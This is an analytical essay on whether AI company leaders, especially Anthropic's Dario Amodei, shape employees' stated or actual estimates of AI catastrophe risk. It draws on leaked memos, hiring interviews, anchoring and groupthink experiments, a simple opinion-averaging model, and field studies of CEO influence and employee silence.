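Between talks, Amodei writes in his own channel on Anthropic's Slack. He told Patel that he often does so to respond to employees' questions or to concerns from internal surveys. Employees therefore also influence him, by choosing some of the topics. Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* reports that his long posts draw equally long replies, which remain as a record of the company's debates. By this account, he argues with staff more as a colleague than as a boss.

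Employees also make fun of him. They came up with the name "Vision Quests", and according to 凤凰网 some joke that he has a derangement syndrome about Altman because he worries so much that OpenAI will control the most powerful AI. Employees afraid to disagree with their chief executive would be unlikely to make that joke, at least where a reporter might hear of it. The same article describes a bunker mentality, in which outsiders struggle to understand the company and employees are intensely loyal to it. Teasing and loyalty are compatible, since people often tease a leader whose main beliefs they share.

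Open debate can also produce agreement. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working at the company in a junior role between October 2022 and May 2023. He found his colleagues brilliant and the leadership "very responsive to criticism", but he doubted that the company's main approach to alignment would work on more capable systems. He kept losing the arguments and concluded that he should be more open-minded. He suppressed his doubts, though no one had told him to be quiet and he still felt intuitively that the work was not what mattered. When founders have spent years on a question, an employee who argues with them will usually lose, whether or not they are right, and may then stop raising it.

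Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, likens Amodei's bluntness to the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, who encourages staff at the fund Bridgewater to criticize even their seniors. Some critics of Dalio's method say it could make employees more closed off. Bridgewater is a very different company, but the worry is plausible for Slack, where a reply to the chief executive may have thousands of readers. Confident writers will enjoy that more than others, so a channel full of long, frank replies could represent the views of only a small part of the staff.

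When leaders talk openly about catastrophe, others seem to find it easier to do so too. Field and colleagues interviewed company researchers, who credited their leaders with encouraging such conversations. At Anthropic the subject was ordinary enough to come up at lunch, though in many offices it would be awkward to say you were worried about human extinction. Vendrov recalls someone saying that they were all there because they were worried about x-risk (existential risk). A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

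Vendrov wrote this account more than three years later, gives only the gist of what people said, and warns that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented. But he signed it, and it is not especially hostile. If he remembers the lunch correctly, ordinary colleagues limited what could be said without any leader's help. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a LessWrong post by a new recruit, mentions an earlier argument that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something probably distorts judgment more than owning company shares does. Most employees may pick up a leader's view this way, from colleagues who sit near them and have heard the talks.

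*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* is a disputed post, and its author has defended it by saying that several employees confirmed that Amodei took the prospect of superintelligence less seriously than they did. This claim is secondhand. But if it is true, Amodei can't be the only source of those employees' opinions, because people who simply copied him would have taken superintelligence only as seriously as he did.

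### Two memos

In 2022, a year after founding Anthropic, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that on AI's current trajectory there was "a 20 to 30 percent chance" that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He added that truly capable AI seemed more powerful or dangerous than nuclear weapons. The Post found the memo in court records, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. The number in the Post's link to the memo appears to match Justia's listing for *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*, a case music publishers brought against the company.

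The range he gave his staff in the memo was higher than the one he gave the public. In 2023 he publicly put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, although that was, if anything, a broader event than the one in the memo. He may have toned the number down for the public, or become slightly more hopeful in the meantime. By September 2025 the difference had gone. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said that he hated the term and then gave 25%, the middle of the memo's range.

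So his opinion seems to have been fairly stable and roughly the same inside and outside the company, which counts against the suspicion that leaders exaggerate the danger for publicity. It also means that anyone looking for anchoring at Anthropic should expect early employees to give figures of up to 30%, somewhat higher than his public statements would suggest. There can't be many such employees, since Vendrov remembers about forty people in the office in late 2022, less than 1% of the workforce four years later. Later recruits are more likely to have learned the figure from a media interview or news story.

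The phrase "current trajectory" also makes the estimate conditional on the industry continuing as it is, and Amodei had founded Anthropic to change how the industry behaves. A reader who accepted the number could therefore take it as a reason to work harder at Anthropic, though without that phrase they might have taken it as a reason to quit.

Amodei sent the second memo to his staff in early 2026, on the day Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and OpenAI announced its own contract within hours of the breakdown. The Information obtained the memo and published it the following week (Peers, *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*). In the memo, Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", Altman's public statements "straight up lies"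 and OpenAI's employees "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*).

Critics pointed out that many of those employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. Amodei apologized for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". OpenAI admitted that its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated some of the terms.

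Amodei's memo is a rare example of a leader telling staff how to regard other people's opinions. An Anthropic employee who believed it would have had less reason to listen to an OpenAI employee on safety, even one who agreed with Anthropic. His apology only partly undid this, because in the statements Nolan quotes he did not say which of the memo's judgments he still held.

*In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political* (Wingfield, Woo and colleagues) reports that this candor also derailed the talks with the Pentagon. Weeks earlier, Amodei had told Patel that one can be "entirely unfiltered" with trusted staff. Semafor observed that Anthropic had become so powerful that every word from its chief executive was a potential news story. A leader in that position has good reason to write internal memos as if they were press releases. Leaks from after March 2026 may therefore reveal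 less about Amodei's private views than the 2022 memo does.

Both documents are reliable evidence of his wording, since one comes from a court file and he apologized for the other. But they are a poor guide to what he usually writes, because lawyers file the documents that help their case and people leak the ones that will attract attention. He may have written many dull or careful memos that never became public.

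### The culture interview

Amodei says he can speak freely because Anthropic tries to employ people he trusts. At OpenAI, where he worked until 2020, he was much more guarded. According to 凤凰网, he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed colleagues printed copies, and his teams made many of their Slack channels private although OpenAI's custom was to share work with everyone. Trust probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since he was also worried about spies. But if a leader speaks openly only to people he has screened, the screening both allows him to be open and limits who hears him.

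Anthropic screens every candidate with a "culture interview", conducted by an employee nominated for the task (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. A former employee said Anthropic suggests the questions but does not fully script them.

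Accounts of the interview's history differ, but they could all be right if the interview is old and the stock question is new. Two former employees told Mills that the question was added later, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, show that candidates were getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, has said the company had a culture interview from day one. The Post also found a mention of the interview on an archived copy of the careers page from May 2022. Even candidates for back-office jobs had to do the interview. In a text message reprinted by Slashdot, one hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that it was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview, presumably as a joke and perhaps to console them.

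None of the reported interview questions asks for a p(doom). Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could pass while someone at 60% fails, if the first is willing to lose money for safety and the second seems to care too much about pay. The interview should therefore make employees more alike in their stated motives than in their risk estimates. The stock question might also widen later discussion a little, because it implies that Anthropic could abandon AI. But in November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (both statements quoted in Fore 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*).

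Recruits also learn outside the interview which motives are welcome. When Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, mentioning that all the founders had done so. He could not tell whether the job depended on it, and said yes. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that rice and beans would be better. Amodei also asks new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says this pushes rivals to copy the practice, and Fore says it has often prompted them to look more closely at Anthropic's policies. Employees who have explained in writing that they chose a company for its principles may also find it awkward to say later that they came for the salary.

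Hiring therefore teaches as well as selects. The culture interview rejects some people who don't share the leader's outlook, and it shows the rest what that outlook is before they have attended a Vision Quest. A candidate who says that the mission matters more than the stock may have believed it for years, may have come to believe it while preparing, or may have worked out that it is the right answer. The last is plausible because some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, according to a Bloomberg report that Mills cites. In a Blind post that could show other candidates what to say, one candidate described admitting that they would be unhappy if the stock became worthless, and said the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

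Anthropic may be able to use its own records to separate the effect of selecting like-minded people from the effect of influencing them after they are hired. Since the interview questions vary, some interviewers are presumably stricter than others. If candidates are assigned to interviewers largely by chance, employees who had a lenient interviewer will on average have been less like-minded when they arrived than those who had a strict one. The company could survey both groups anonymously two years later. If their answers no longer differed, that would point to influence after hiring, provided the employees who disagreed had not simply left. A lasting difference would mean that selection had mattered more.

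Anthropic's early employees needed little persuading about AI risk. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the first employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. The company had 2,500 employees in February 2026, by Amodei's figure, and 5,300 when it sold shares to the public in November, so more than half of them had been there for less than ten months. The average employee's stake was by then worth more than $40 million. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision.

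Mills, citing one unnamed source, writes that Amodei himself has questioned whether the newcomers are joining for the right reasons. Within two days of Axios first reporting the worry, Futurism retold it under the headline *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026). There is no sign that he said anything of the kind, and Landymore's article says only that he is concerned about people joining for the money. Because the retelling turned a private worry into a public insult, it is a good reason to check the earliest version of any such story.

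If the worry is justified, people who joined in 2026 for the pay offer a test of whether the company shapes what its employees say, because they did not arrive with the founders' beliefs. If, after a year or two of fortnightly talks, they sound like the employees of 2021, then either the talks and their colleagues changed their minds or they learned what to say.

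## Experiments on anchoring and on leaders who speak first

Nobody can observe what a company's staff would have believed if their chief executive had kept quiet. To address this problem, psychologists randomly assign people to hear different numbers or work under different kinds of leader. Differences between the groups then can't come from selection, and outside events affect the groups alike. But most participants in these experiments have been students answering questions they had no particular reason to care about.

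### How far a number moves an estimate

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe the best-known demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. The participant then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10 and 45 when it showed 65. Participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had good reason to ignore the number. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

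The *anchoring index* expresses the size of such an effect as the difference between the two groups' answers divided by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. If the index for AI risk were also 0.36, employees who had heard their chief executive say 25% would give answers about five points higher than employees who had heard 10%. Those figures are the two ends of the range Amodei gave in 2023. A five-point difference would be hard to detect because individual estimates run from 0% to 100%. If employees' estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, an experimenter would need about 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a survey of a few dozen staff could easily miss it.

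The anchoring effect is not in much doubt. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated several anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. Anchoring produced some of the largest effects in the project. For this report, it matters more whether anchoring works on people who know the subject. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents in Tucson information packs that differed only in the asking price, then had them inspect and value a real house. The agents' valuations followed the asking price, although they mostly denied relying on it. Kahneman later put the anchoring index at 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for business students who did the same task, so professional experience seems to have helped only a little.

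Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an asking price is usually set by someone who knows something about the house, so the agents may have been partly right to move their estimates toward it. Staff may likewise have good reason to move toward a chief executive's view, because the chief executive has seen models that most of them have not.

Altman and Hassabis have avoided giving a probability, but leaders can affect estimates without stating one. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little, so the order alone created an anchor. An employee who starts from the consideration a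 leader puts first may likewise adjust too little for the rest.

How a leader describes the route to catastrophe could matter too. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting that they would draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to taking a bet with an even chance. They also preferred the even bet to betting that they would draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough. They therefore overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong.

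Amodei's 2026 essay lists several separate ways in which AI could cause a disaster. By this reasoning, we would expect its readers to underestimate the total risk. But Tversky and Kahneman also suggest that vividly described difficulties make an expedition seem more dangerous than it is, and Amodei's scenarios are vivid. The two effects work in opposite directions, so it would be hard to guess from the essay alone whether an Anthropic employee's estimate would rise or fall.

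### Percentages, odds and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect on estimates of extinction, with no leader involved. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" and showed them ten probabilities for comparison, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

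The new answers were lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, so the respondents can't have had a settled estimate of either risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* took this as very strong evidence of anchoring, since people asked for a percentage tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99. Another thought the rare events in the list were the more likely anchors. Both could be right, because the follow-up changed both the format and the examples. The commenters proposed separating the two effects by showing the same rare events as percentages, and by asking for odds after a list of fairly common events. People had to answer each survey in the format they were given, so the results don't show which of the two answers, if either, was closer to what they believed.

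When a chief executive says "25%", staff who discuss the remark will probably answer in percentages too. Someone who considers extinction possible but wildly unlikely may say 1% because it sounds suitably small, when they might have said one in a million if they were using odds. The percentage format would then raise the figures that employees state even if nobody had moved their estimate towards 25%.

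Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most evidence on how to ask for forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Researchers know much less about which method to trust for rarer events. His team spent about six months writing definitions for its forecasting tournament and gave participants three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Listeners at an all-hands meeting get no comparable definitions. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said she used to have no idea whether people who called AI risk "high" meant 2%, 40% or 80%.

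### Leaders who state a preference

Leaders communicate more than numbers, and staff hear them in the company of colleagues. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant sat among several people who were secretly working for the experimenter. Each person in turn said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but when all the others gave the same wrong answer, participants agreed with them about a third of the time. When one other person answered correctly, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. One open dissenter may therefore make a large difference at work. In Vendrov's story, the teammate who said over lunch that some of them just thought the technology was cool could have been that dissenter for someone else at the table.

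Asch's participants could see the right answer, but employees discussing extinction cannot. Muzafer Sherif's 1936 experiment is closer to the employees' situation, since he asked people to judge the movement of a single point of light. The textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* describes how people who voiced their judgments together gave middling estimates, and the extreme ones disappeared. When a question is this uncertain, people may be sincere in moving towards the others' judgments, and doing so may even be sensible.

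Neither experiment had a leader. Most experiments that did tested *groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when the members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop appraising their options realistically. Janis developed the theory from American policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He held that groupthink requires a cohesive group and is more likely when the group is isolated, under stress and ideologically uniform, and when its leader pushes a favored solution. Its symptoms include self-censorship, a belief in the group's own morality and a low opinion of its opponents. AI companies seem to fit this description, especially given Amodei's memo about gullible people at OpenAI, but so do most committed groups, which is one reason to look at the experiments.

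*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes two experiments that varied the leader's behavior. Flowers (1977) gave teams of undergraduates a school personnel crisis to resolve. Some leaders had been taught to press for their own decision and for unanimity, and others to keep the discussion open. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the team members already knew one another made no difference. Leana (1985) gave college students a hypothetical business problem, and again teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions.

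*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that teams with directive leaders in Leana's experiment also tended to accept the solution their leader had announced early on, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of the other teams agreed with theirs. This is a laboratory example of what the claim about AI companies describes when it is limited to what employees say. The leaders changed what the group endorsed without persuading its members, and may even have made them like the solution less. An outsider who saw only the group's decision would have overestimated the members' support for it.

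Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink and found fairly consistent evidence that leaders who favor one option do harm. One exception was a study by Moorhead and Montanari (1986), in which groups whose leaders promoted a solution discouraged dissent more but considered more alternatives. In another experiment, *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted a solution discussed fewer facts and decided faster, while groups of people prone to conform were no more susceptible to groupthink than others. If that carries over to companies, hiring independent-minded people may not protect a company much from a leader who announces the answer at the start.

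The evidence for the rest of Janis's theory is weak. Aldag and Fuller found little support for the full model and no study that had tested all of it. Cohesion, which Janis considered essential, had no consistent effect. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies by Mullen and colleagues (1994), which Esser summarizes, found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion may do harm in large groups held together by personal liking. Several experiments found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. The intense loyalty that reporters describe at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that its employees are holding back, and people may find it easier to contradict colleagues they trust. In one of the few results that support Janis, Courtright (1978) found that cohesive groups disagreed less than other groups when he told them that time was short and that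 they should cooperate. AI companies that believe they are in a race give their staff similar instructions.

Aldag and Fuller also doubt how much the findings about leaders prove, because a group whose leader doesn't allow it to explore alternatives will, almost by definition, explore fewer of them. That objection applies to counts of solutions and facts, but not to Leana's finding on private agreement, where either result was possible.

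Historians and political scientists have looked for the same pattern among people with real power. *Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996) found that faulty decision-making was associated with the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership, but not with the homogeneity of the group. McCauley (1989) reexamined Janis's cases to see whether the advisers had believed what they said. As Esser reports, he concluded that in four of six groupthink decisions they had come to accept the group's view. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, some had agreed in public without being convinced. There are thus precedents among presidential advisers both for the claim that leaders shape what staff believe and for the claim that they shape what staff say. Paul 't Hart (1990) found that officials in the Iran–Contra affair complied in advance with what they thought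 President Reagan wanted. A leader who says little about a subject, as Hassabis does about probabilities, could therefore still influence what staff say about it.

One weakness of these case studies is that researchers who know a decision ended in disaster are likely to find fault with how it was made. Directive leaders also aren't always harmful, as Peterson (1997) argues from historical and experimental groups in *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making*. For example, a chief executive can be directive by insisting on hearing every objection before speaking.

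### What happens when the leader keeps talking

An experiment usually exposes people to an anchor or a leader once, whereas employees may hear the same leader for years. A simple model, related to one that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, shows how small effects could accumulate. Suppose that staff begin with an average p(doom) of 5% and that their leader always says 25%. In each round, every employee forms a new estimate by giving a weight of 0.2 to the leader's number and 0.8 to the current average of the group:

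new average = 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × old average

The average goes from 5 to 9, then 12.2, then 14.8. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 25, so after *t* rounds the average is 25 − 20 × 0.8^*t*. Everyone eventually agrees with the leader, and a smaller weight only delays this. With a weight of 0.05 and one round every two weeks, as often as Amodei addresses his staff, the average would still be close to 20% after a year.

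The result depends on employees forgetting why they first said 5%. Suppose instead that they give a weight of 0.2 to the leader, 0.5 to the group and 0.3 to their own original evidence, which still points to 5% on average.

| Round | No weight on own evidence | Weight of 0.3 on own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 11% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 12% |
| 10 | 22.9% | 13% |
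| Eventually | 25% | 13% |

The two columns are identical after one round, so a single experiment could not tell them apart, but they differ greatly in the long run. When people keep some weight on their own evidence, the final average depends only on how that weight compares with the weight they give the leader: (0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 5) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 13. The weight they give one another affects only how quickly they reach that average.

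Individual differences also survive under the second rule, though they shrink. An engineer whose own evidence points to 1% ends at 11.8%, and one whose evidence points to 20% ends at 17.5%, so a gap of 19 points narrows to less than six. Under the first rule, the two would hold the same opinion after a single round. Someone looking for a leader's influence should therefore check how far apart employees' estimates are as well as how high they are, although selection would also narrow the range.

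This model assumes that the leader's estimate stays fixed. If the leader also moved a tenth of the way towards the staff average each round, and the staff gave no weight to their own evidence, the two would meet at about 18%. Real employees also have to guess what their colleagues think. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated the long-range forecasts that others would give. If staff wrongly thought the group's average was 15%, the first round would take them to 17% instead of 9%, so the mistake would move them twice as far as the leader did.

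Discussion sometimes moves people beyond the most extreme opinion in the company, which averaging opinions can't do. *Group Decision Making* describes groups whose positions after discussion were more extreme than any member's initial one, an effect called group polarization. One explanation is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favor. Discussion could therefore make a worried workforce more worried than its leader.

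### Anchoring and reasonable deference

The model's arithmetic would be the same whether employees were swayed by a meaningless number or learned from someone who knew more. A chief executive sees unreleased AI models, hears the results of safety tests early and talks to other chief executives. An employee who hears a chief executive say 25% and raises their own estimate from 5% to 10% may therefore be acting sensibly.

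One difference is that deference should depend on the source. People who defer should change their estimates more for a leader who has seen alarming test results than for one who is guessing, and not at all for a number from a wheel of fortune. They should also reverse the change if they learn that a reporter misquoted the leader, whereas people who are merely anchored may not. And they should change their estimates only once for each piece of information. In the averaging model, employees who hear the same 25% every two weeks treat it as new evidence each time, which respect for the leader can't justify.

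An experiment could separate deference from anchoring by dividing staff into three groups. The first would see no number, the second would see the chief executive's number, and the third would see the same number with a note that a computer had picked it at random. Any difference between the first and third groups' answers would be due to anchoring. If the chief executive's number moved answers further than the random one, the extra movement would be due to deference or a wish to please. Making answers anonymous should reduce the wish to please.

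Even when employees defer to a leader for good reasons, their warnings become weaker evidence of risk. To judge how much those warnings add to what the leader said, an outsider would need to know what the employees thought before they heard the leader, or what they have seen for themselves.

### From students to specialists

The students in Leana's and Flowers's experiments met briefly to solve a made-up problem that they had probably never thought about before. AI researchers may have argued about extinction for a decade. People with well-developed opinions have more reasons to question a new estimate, so the experiments could easily overstate how much specialists would change their minds.

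The forecasting tournament that Karger helped run supports this. From June to October 2022, experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated the risks to humanity and could earn money by persuading one another. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, against 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Karger and colleagues report that after four months neither side had materially moved the other. Even very weak averaging, with each side moving 5% of the way towards the other every week, would have closed about five-sixths of the gap in 17 weeks.

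In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, citing slow written threads, mostly anonymous teammates, and waits of more than a week for a reply. Participants also had no bosses among them. The tournament shows that specialists can resist their peers' arguments for months, which is reassuring about anchoring, but it is weak evidence about how they respond to a chief executive who speaks to them in person.

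A talk at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to an all-hands meeting. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 audience members' anonymous estimates, before and after the event, of how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject, by 10 among those with moderate knowledge, and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

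If we take the book's title as an estimate of roughly 100%, people who were nearly new to the subject moved about a quarter of the way towards the speaker's view, and people who had read a lot about it moved about a sixteenth. The weight of 0.2 in the averaging model is therefore plausible for a single talk to newcomers, but much too high for people who know the subject well. These shifts don't measure anchoring, though, because they came from an hour of arguments as well as from the speaker's confidence. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, without a control group, on an audience that had chosen to attend, and some of them may have given the answer they thought was expected.

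Laboratory groups may also understate a leader's influence. Aldag and Fuller point out that these groups lack the lasting power relationships of real organizations. An employee who annoys a leader may lose a promotion or the chance to work on an interesting project, risks that a student in a one-hour team doesn't face. Specialists should be harder to persuade than students but could have stronger reasons to keep quiet. If so, the experiments are a better guide to the direction of a leader's effect than to its size.

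Not everyone at an AI company is a specialist, and most of Anthropic's staff in late 2026 had joined recently. The evidence from Harvard suggests that leaders' statements would be most likely to change the estimates of those who had thought little about extinction before they joined.

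## Field studies of chief executives and employee silence

Studies of real companies are a better guide than experiments to what people do when their own careers are at stake. But researchers can't randomly assign employees to chief executives, which makes it harder to separate a leader's influence from differences in who works for that leader.

### Donations that follow the chief executive

The most direct evidence that employees follow their leader's opinions comes from American elections. Candidates for federal office must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2017), in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?*, used these records to compare the donations of chief executives and employees at 2,181 large American companies between 1999 and 2014. On average, a company's employees gave $1,468 more to a candidate the chief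 executive supported than to one the chief executive did not. The average for all candidates was $784, so employees gave roughly three times as much to candidates the chief executive supported.

Chief executives and employees may support the same candidates because they have the same interests. A mine owner and a miner, for example, could both oppose a candidate who wants to close the mine. To test this, Babenko and colleagues examined 1,023 changes of chief executive. Only 16% of the candidates the new leaders supported had also received money from their predecessors. After the change, employees gave $1,322 more to each of the new leader's candidates and $413 less to each of the old leader's. The pattern was similar in the 302 cases where the old chief executive had died or had left at 65 or older, changes that politics is unlikely to have caused.

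A new chief executive might also replace staff with people who agree. To check this, the economists looked only at employees who had donated both before and after the change. Their donations shifted about a third less than those of the whole workforce. Hiring and departures therefore probably account for no more than a third of the effect, and the rest comes from people who stayed and gave to different candidates.

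Fedaseyeu, Babenko and Zhang also report, in a summary of the version published in 2020, that employees whose donations did not match their chief executive's preferences were more likely to leave. They could not tell whether these employees resigned or were dismissed. At an AI company, either kind of departure would make the remaining staff sound more like their leader.

At companies whose previous chief executive had given no money to politicians, Babenko and colleagues found that about 70% of the new leader's effect came from employees who had previously donated to both parties. The rest came from employees who already favored the new leader's party. Employees who had given only to the other party did not noticeably change their donations. Similarly, Soares's talk at Harvard influenced newcomers to the subject much more than people who knew it well.

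Leaders who campaigned openly had more influence. Companies that spend more than $2,000 per election urging their staff to support or oppose a candidate must report it. The effect was about five times as large at the few companies that reported such spending. In one extreme case, Robert Murray, the chief executive of the coal company Murray Energy, held a fundraiser for the presidential candidate Rick Perry in September 2011. No employee had given Perry money before the event, and immediately afterwards they gave close to $100,000. A former employee later sued, claiming that the company had fired her for not donating to Murray's candidates.

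The study can't show whether these employees had changed their minds. Donations are public, so an employee might give to a candidate to please the boss and then vote for someone else. The results are therefore strong evidence for the speech version of the claim and weaker evidence for the belief version. The finding about opponents counts a little against fear as the main explanation, since frightened employees would have had reason to donate to the new leader's candidates even if they preferred the other party. But they might have decided that giving nothing to those candidates was safe enough.

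Choosing a candidate is also different from estimating the probability of extinction. Employees may reasonably assume that the chief executive knows which senator will help the company, and the effect was stronger for politicians on committees that oversaw the company's industry. It's less clear that running a company makes someone a good judge of whether AI will kill everyone. But donating to a candidate costs money, unlike adopting the boss's p(doom), so the donations could understate how readily staff go along with a leader's opinions.

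### Why employees keep quiet

Donation records contain almost no information about employees who disagree but don't act on it, so researchers have mostly had to ask them. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who worked full time while studying for a business degree. Of these, 34 (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and that this would damage relationships they valued.

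One occasion was enough to count toward that 85%, and the participants had volunteered for a study of speaking up, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The interviews are more useful for showing which subjects people avoided. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, and 35% mentioned problems with how the organization ran. About a quarter of the participants could speak only to certain people or about certain things, and most of these felt able to discuss their own tasks but not wider problems in the organization. An AI researcher in that position might freely criticize the design of a safety test but never ask whether the company should be training the model.

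Morrison and Milliken had proposed in 2000 that such silence often starts with top managers. In *Sounds of Silence*, they explain that managers feel threatened by criticism, especially from subordinates. Many also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. They therefore ask for few opinions and react badly to unwelcome ones. Employees talk to each other and conclude, sometimes on poor evidence, that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. For example, if someone criticizes a plan and then misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, colleagues may blame the criticism. Managers hear no objections and assume that employees agree with them.

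Anthropic fits this theory only in part. Amodei's remark that everyone is on the same page about the mission would worry Morrison and Milliken, but he also surveys staff, answers their concerns in writing and lets them argue back. The theory also predicts that employees are more likely to develop a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous when they work together for years. That belief should form less easily at companies that double in size every year, although new employees may have to rely more on stories about what happened to earlier critics.

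In a study of a restaurant chain, the organizational psychologists James Detert and Ethan Burris found that staff spoke up more when their manager was open to ideas (*Leadership behavior and employee voice*, 2007). Psych Safety's detailed summary of the paper, also titled *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, describes the effects as modest. Among 3,149 crew members, the leader's behavior accounted for an additional 6% of the variation in how much people spoke up. Among 223 shift managers, whom the researchers followed for ten months, the figure was 2% after allowing for how much each had spoken up before.

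The first figure may be too high, because the crew members rated both their manager and themselves, and a bad mood could lower both ratings. But both figures may be too low for other industries. An unhappy cook can easily move to another restaurant, so Detert and Burris suggested that a leader's openness might matter more to people who would find it harder to leave.

They also measured *transformational leadership*, which means inspiring people with a vision and encouraging them to put the group's goals first. In the ten-month study, openness predicted whether people spoke up, but transformational leadership did not. The researchers suggested that some inspiring behavior can be "both empowering and confining". This is a reason not to judge an AI company by how passionately its chief executive talks about the mission. An employee who hears an inspiring talk about building AI safely may feel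 more committed to the company but no more willing to say that its plan is wrong.

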